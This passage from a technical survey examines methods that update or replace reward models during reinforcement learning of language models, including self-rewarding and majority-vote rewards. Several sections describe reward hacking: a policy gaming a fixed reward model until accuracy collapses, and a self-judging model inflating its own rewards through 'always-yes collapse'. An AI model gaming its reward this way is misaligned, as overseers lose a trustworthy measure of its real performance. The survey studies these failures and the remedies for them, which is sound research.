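On a realistic chat task, D2PO improved the gold reward more than competing methods with at most 500 new labels. Scores on AlpacaEval, a separate chat benchmark, showed no consistent pattern. The gold reward on the chat task was GPT-4's rating or another reward model's score, so a policy could raise it without improving by other standards.

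### Preventing a collapse without raising the plateau

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model at every training step on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. It mainly checks whether the solution's answer matches the reference.

They used a learned model because the usual rule-based checker often fails to recognise correct answers in an unfamiliar format. On a test set of answers from many models, the checker's approvals were reliable (345 of 360 were correct), but it wrongly rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers.

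At each step, the reward model's update starts with a sampled solution that the checker accepts. A second language model rewrites the solution to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new version is wrong. The method then trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. The paper's own average for the fixed reward model on Qwen, 38.91, does not match those scores.

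| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the fixed reward model, the model being trained clearly gamed the reward. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1, and accuracy ended at 29.7%. Updating the reward model prevented this, with the average reward staying near 0.5 and accuracy finishing at 58.1%.

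But the policy with the fixed reward model had already reached 58% before it collapsed, about the same as the final score with updates. Updating the reward model preserved the gains but added little to them. Training with the rule-based checker, which the policy could not game in the same way, led to a final score of 57.6%. All three rewards took the policy to roughly the same level, so something else probably set the limit, perhaps the policy's exploration, its size or the 10,000 training questions.

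The reward model's accuracy on a standard test was 89.4% before training and stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates. This difference is too small to explain why the run with the fixed reward model collapsed and the run with the updated one did not. The errors that caused the collapse must have involved unusual answers that the test did not contain, and the updates apparently corrected those errors as they appeared. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers would have given an earlier warning.

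Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no gaming in 100 steps with a much larger judge. Hong and colleagues used a reward model about the same size as the policy and saw collapse after about 120 steps. A longer run with the larger judge would show whether its size prevented gaming or only delayed it.

### Learning to judge as an extra task

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025), a multimodal method, updates the judge by training a single model both to answer questions and to judge answers. The reward for answering always comes from the answer key. After scoring a group of answers, the method reuses them to train the model to decide whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and revise a wrong answer.

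The table gives average scores in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks of mathematics with images and on four measures of judging ability.

| Training | Mathematics | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Answering and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Full method, including revision | 58.8 | 54.1 |

The judge did not select any of the policy's training answers, so its greater accuracy cannot have improved the rewards for answering. Learning to judge must have helped the policy directly, perhaps because recognising an error teaches the model to avoid it. The results therefore do not show that a weak reward model had been limiting the policy.

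Revision makes the source of the gain harder to identify. At test time, the model checks its own answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The policy trained only to answer scored 56.6% with this procedure, which is the closer comparison for the full method's 58.8%. The remaining 2.2 points could come from better judgments about when to try again, or from better sampling, because practice at revision helps the model find answers it missed at first. An experiment could measure the improvement in sampling without the judge's influence by having both models revise the same wrong answers and using the answer key to decide when to stop.

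Without any training, the revision procedure lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 39.9%. Liu, Zang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent misjudgements. A second attempt helps only if the model can tell a wrong answer from a right one, so extra sampling can be harmful when the judge is poor.

### Criteria that change with the policy

For tasks without an answer key, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. As in the virtual try-on experiment, the scores do little to distinguish better answers from worse ones once nearly every answer meets the criteria.

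In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric generator alongside the policy. At each step, the generator writes several rubrics for a question, and the judge scores every answer under every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The generator gets a higher reward if a rubric spreads the scores out, covers different aspects of quality, resembles an existing rubric for the question, and helps the policy improve its answer.

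In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions and tested on 1,000 hard ones. Before reinforcement learning, the policy earned 23.8% of the available points. Training with the dataset's fixed rubrics raised this to 27.8%, and training with evolving rubrics raised it to 36.6%. Both runs started from the same policy, so the choice of reward made a substantial difference.

Not all of that difference came from updating the rubrics. In five further runs, Ding and colleagues removed one or more parts of the generator's reward, and the policy scored between 29.1% and 34.5%. One of these runs froze the generator completely, and the policy still scored higher than it did with the dataset's rubrics. They suggest that criteria written by a copy of the policy's underlying model are easier for the policy to learn from. Averaging over several rubrics may also have reduced errors in the scores.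 The frozen generator is therefore the right baseline for measuring the effect of updating.

The fixed rubrics also harmed performance on MT-Bench, a general conversation test scored out of ten. The policy's first-turn score fell from 7.5 to 6.0 with fixed rubrics and rose to 7.7 with evolving ones. This is consistent with the policy learning to satisfy a particular list of criteria without becoming more helpful in general.

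A version without existing rubrics to guide the generator scored 34.0% on the medical test, close to the full method. On a second medical benchmark, it scored 41.7%, below both the original model (56.0%) and the full method (60.5%). The benefit outside the original test therefore depended on outside guidance about what makes a good answer. A reward for spreading out scores does not ensure that better answers score higher. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same judge model for training and testing.

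### Sorting groups by what has failed

Nearly equal rewards for a group of answers can mean that the reward model cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, or that the policy wrote much the same answer every time. RACE, a method from *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tries to tell these cases apart for each group.

The first model examined was a Qwen3-8B that alternated between training as a policy and training as a rubric generator on a fixed schedule. At five points during training, it generated a group of answers to each of the same 100 prompts. All answers in a group received an identical reward in 27 to 32% of groups through step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000. Performance plateaued despite the regular rubric updates, with the average on five benchmarks rising only from 60.8% to 61.0% between steps 500 and 1,000.

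RACE sorts each group of answers in two stages. It first checks whether the rewards have a low standard deviation or many ties. For example, if seven of eight answers get the same score, 21 of the 28 pairs are tied. If the rewards vary too little, RACE then measures how varied the answers are, using repeated three-word sequences and how similar the answers are in meaning.

| Rewards | Answers | Diagnosis | What RACE does |
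|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Not checked | Informative | Trains the policy on the group |
| Nearly equal | Similar by both measures | Diversity has collapsed | Leaves the group out |
| Nearly equal | Varied by at least one measure | Rubric has failed | Leaves the group out and saves a pair of answers for rubric training |

RACE switches to rubric training when too many groups have high and nearly equal rewards, and returns to policy training when the rubrics stop improving. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that it had the best average performance of the methods they compared and beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks.

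This result supports updating the reward when it stops distinguishing between answers. The result is weaker evidence about exploration, because RACE does nothing to make a policy's answers more varied. Excluding the collapsed groups only prevents GRPO from magnifying small, possibly random differences in reward.

The diagnosis can also be wrong. Eight correct answers with different wording may deserve equal rewards, but RACE would classify the group as a rubric failure and train the rubric generator to separate two equally good answers. The training reward favours rubrics that preserve the order of the old scores, and if those scores were tied, an arbitrary rule sets the order. The generator can therefore earn a high reward for separating answers on grounds unrelated to quality.

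Researchers could estimate how often this happens by comparing a sample of the supposed rubric failures with a trusted measure of quality. In a task with an answer key, they could use the same check to count how many uninformative groups come from a failed reward model, how many from a policy that repeats itself, and how many from a policy that has mastered the question.

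## What happens when the model judges its own outputs

Updating a reward model usually requires new labels, which are expensive to collect after every round. If the policy judged its own answers, training might improve its judging along with its answers, without new labels. This might remove the limit set by a fixed reward model.

### Three rounds of self-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, now an old model, using its scores of its own responses. They trained the first version, M1, on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 example judgments that agreed with human rankings. M1 then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times on a five-point scale. They used DPO to train M2 on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. M2 produced the pairs for M3 in the same way, so only two of the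 three training rounds used the model's own rewards.

In the table, judging accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model ranks the same way people did. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Judging accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Average response length | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on responses only | 65.1 | – | – | 50.7 |
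| M1 | 78.7 | 9.9 | 1,092 | 60.3 |
| M2 | 80.4 | 15.4 | 1,552 | 59.3 |
| M3 | 81.7 | 20.4 | 2,552 | 57.7 |

Judging improved in both self-rewarding rounds, although neither round added examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instructions for judging better. But the gains of 1.7 and 1.3 points are close to sampling error on 541 evaluation examples. Earlier training on examples of judging based on human rankings had added 13.6 points. In the last round, the share of prompts for which the model matched the full human ranking stayed at 14.3%, and the responses it gave a perfect score were slightly less often the ones people ranked first.

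The evaluation also used a fixed set of human-written responses. Such a set can miss errors in judging the model's newest responses, as the standard test missed errors in Hong and colleagues' reward model.

The win rate rose by about five points in each round, with no sign of levelling off. Responses also more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the gain, since judges tend to favour longer ones. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to saturate in realistic settings. Training M3 with M1 as the judge would show how much the improvement in judging contributed.

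### A theory of growing confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical account of repeated self-rewarding. Their model does not write judgements. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

r(y) = log π(y).

Each round maximises this reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the current policy. With unlimited data, the update raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose β is 1 and the policy answers the question about |x| with 2 (wrong) 60% of the time and 5 (right) 40% of the time. Each round squares and rescales these probabilities, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

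The theorem concerns how often the final policy lacks confidence in its own favourite answer. It assumes that the class of models under consideration contains the ideal result of each update. It also assumes that the policy's confidence in its favourite answer never falls below some c > 0, on any prompt or in any round, and that the log-probability of the favourite always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ. Let n be the number of training pairs per round, T the number of rounds, and κ₀ the average over prompts of 1 divided by the starting policy's confidence. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which final confidence is 1 − δ or less is at most

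1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The second term in the brackets reflects the influence of the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, each round divides it by about 3.3. The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. They interpret the early gains and later plateau in previous experiments as a sign of this decay.

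Under these assumptions, rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. Since c is a lower limit on confidence that includes the starting model's, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round. More importantly, the favourite answer need not be correct. The policy that becomes 96% sure of the wrong value of |x| counts as a success by the theorem's standard. The theorem explains why self-rewarding can stabilise, but it gives no reason to expect the policy's answers to improve.

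### Repeated rounds at four model sizes

Song and colleagues measured how much a model could still gain from judging its own answers after each round of self-training. They trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. In each round, the latest model answered the questions, wrote a short justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect for each answer, and trained on the answers it had judged correct. The gain in accuracy from this filtering, called the generation-verification gap, fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and after four on MATH.

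The gap closed at a similar rate in all four models, so making the policy and its judge larger together did not produce more rounds of improvement. The judges may still have differed in capability. If the gap halves every round, the gains add up to twice the first gap. At that rate, filtering would add about 8 points in total to the 7B model, which started with a gap of 4.07 points, and about 3.6 to the 14B model, which started with a gap of 1.79.

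The consistency of a model's verdicts may affect the rate of improvement more than their accuracy does, because a filter that always gives the same verdicts removes nothing more after its first round. Song and colleagues had models judge each answer 64 times, and the larger models gave most answers nearly the same verdict every time. In iterative self-training, the judge changes between rounds, but it trains only on solving problems, so it may keep making the same errors when it judges.

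How the model gave its verdict also affected the rate. When the 7B model scored answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the first gap was larger, about 7 points, but vanished after one round. This method immediately pushed accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, while written verdicts raised accuracy slightly on most questions. Requiring an answer to pass both checks raised the 7B model's first gap to 9.0 points, so one model can provide more than one useful check. Song and colleagues did not report repeated rounds with the combined check.

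Pass@K rose over the rounds for small K and fell for large K, so some rare correct answers disappeared. To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the 7B run with other judges. Pass@K at large K still fell with a fixed 72B judge, but not when they used the true answers to judge outputs. They explain that an imperfect judge repeatedly accepts the same wrong answer to some questions, until the policy gives little else for those questions. In this experiment, judging errors caused the loss of exploration, although Pass@K would not detect a loss of variety among correct solutions.

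### Raising the reward by approving more

Song and colleagues also asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, and the most common score was 10 for every model they checked. Training can make this leniency worse when one set of weights produces both the answers and the scores. If θ stands for the weights, the average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · r_θ(y),

and its slope has two parts:

∇J = Σ r_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇r_θ(y).

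The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of answers the policy already gives. An implementation can drop the second part by treating scores as constants, but training the policy may still make the judge more lenient because the two share weights.

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are good, and its judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The average reward is 0.66. It would rise to 0.90 if every answer became good, but to 1.00 if the judge approved everything, even if the answers were no better.

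Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call this failure "always-yes collapse". They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, turned each instruction into a checklist, and Command R7B judged its own answers item by item. Its reward was based on the share of items it judged satisfied. They also tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements, such as a word limit, are checked by exact rules. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose.

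The remedy has three parts:

- The model votes several times on each checklist item, which reduces noise.
- It also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers where the votes were clear.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on items with at least one "yes", in answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

With three votes, labelled examples and a strong penalty, the score after 100 steps was 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding the model's own recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. The table compares the best version with other judges. These used the same source of checklists, except for the exact rules, which don't need checklists.

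| Judge | Steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |
| Exact rules | 200 | 87.2 |

A frozen copy of the policy was useless as a judge, and the safeguarded version did better, which gives some support for letting the judge improve. But the gain of 3.1 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, about 2.6 points. The gain also depended on labelled judging examples, which Dash and colleagues list as a limitation. Practice at judging may also have helped the policy directly, as it did in SPARK. Separate, larger judges raised the score much more, though in runs with twice as many steps. The safeguarded runs were too short to show whether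 the safeguards would work for the 400 steps over which the unprotected run collapsed.

### Majority votes as a reward

A common way to train multimodal models without labels is majority voting. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, describes this as replacing the answer key with a consensus among samples. The method works only where a program can check whether two answers are the same, so it has no equivalent for a robot's movements.

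Majority voting rewards the right answer on questions that the policy usually gets right, but it rewards the wrong answer on questions where one wrong answer dominates. Suppose a policy gives only two answers to a question, and the wrong one has a probability of 60%. With nine samples, the wrong answer wins the vote 73% of the time. If training raises its probability to 70%, it wins 90% of the time, and at 80% it wins 98% of the time. Each time the wrong answer wins, training makes it more likely to win again, and the right answer soon earns almost no reward. When the two answers are about equally likely at the start, chance can decide which one takes the lead.

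### A frozen copy as the judge

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, tried to weaken this effect in two ways. They replaced the all-or-nothing vote with the share of samples that agree, so an answer given by three of eight samples earns 0.375. They also had a frozen copy of the starting policy score each whole solution from 0 to 1, then multiplied the share by a factor based on that score.

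The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Pass@10 is an average over two benchmarks, MathVision and DynaMath.

| Reward | MathVision (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 34.6 | 57 |
| Majority vote | 27.5 | 35.4 | 48 |
| Vote share and frozen judge | 30.9 | 37.9 | 54 |
| Answer key | 29.1 | 37.7 | 53 |

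The new reward did as well as an answer key here and slightly worse on two other training sets (37.0% on average, against 37.7% and 37.5%). Majority voting improved accuracy but lowered Pass@10 by nine points, three times the drop with the new reward. It also made some models worse. Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 12.8% to 9.6% on MathVision, whereas the new reward raised it to 16.3%.

At the settings Wu, Shi and colleagues published, the judge can hardly correct a wrong majority, although they present it as a way to do so. The factor ranges only from about 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best. With eight samples, the closest vote that isn't a tie is four to three, where the larger share is a third higher than the smaller. The judge can therefore break ties and rank solutions that reach the same answer, but it cannot put a less common answer ahead of a more common one.

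Yet adding the judge to the vote share raised accuracy on MathVision from 25.2% to 30.1%, before a final change to the update rule. This may be because, when all eight samples agree, only the judge's scores separate them, and standard GRPO magnifies small differences. The benefit would then come from ranking solutions that reach the same answer, as with Liu and colleagues' PRM.

This design again uses a fixed reward model, so it has the same limits. Wu, Shi and colleagues leave open how to improve a model beyond its judge's ability. They suggest that the judge should apply stricter standards as training proceeds and detect automatically when it needs an update.

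### Rewarding agreement between steps

Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha (2026) used no judge in *IREASONER*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,500 images with no accompanying questions or answers. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a question about an image, and another, the solver, answers it five times. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are moderately split, for example three to two.

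The solver's reward starts from the share of samples that agree on the answer. To reward similar reasoning too, the method turns each step into a vector, averages the vectors for the same step across the samples that gave the majority answer, and rewards a solution for staying close to those averages. Early steps count more because they usually describe what is in the image.

Accuracy on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics with diagrams, rose from 43.8% to 45.9%, the largest gain among eight benchmarks. An all-or-nothing majority reward lowered it to 42.1%, while using the vote share without the step comparison raised it to 44.7%. On ChartQA, which has short answers about charts, the step comparison reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.8%. Similarity also does not prove that the reasoning is sound, and a correct solution by a rare method scores lower than one that uses a common method. The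 step reward might therefore narrow the range of solutions even when the majority is right.

Sunil and colleagues checked their reward against the correct answers during training but did not use the results to train. The majority answer was correct about 76% of the time in the first 1,000 steps and 93% in the last 500, so in most cases the policy apparently did not keep repeating its early mistakes. But the proposer was also changing, and the later questions may have been easier for a majority to get right. Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently wrong majority can still reinforce its own error.

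### Rounds and controls

Jiang defines a cycle as one pass through choosing tasks, sampling, scoring and updating. By that definition, one round of Yuan and colleagues' method is a cycle, and so is each update in online reinforcement learning with fresh samples. Two self-rewarding rounds with thousands of pairs each and 2,500 steps of iReasoner are therefore very different tests of whether a self-judging loop keeps working.

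Jiang also argues that researchers cannot attribute a gain to self-evolution without comparing the system with a version that has the same budget but no self-evolution. For a judge that improves with the policy, the matching control is a frozen copy of the same judge, with the same samples, labels and number of updates. Dash and colleagues came closest to this comparison, but their frozen judge had no labelled examples to learn from and cast a single vote per item, so the 3.2-point difference between the two runs cannot be attributed to the updates alone.
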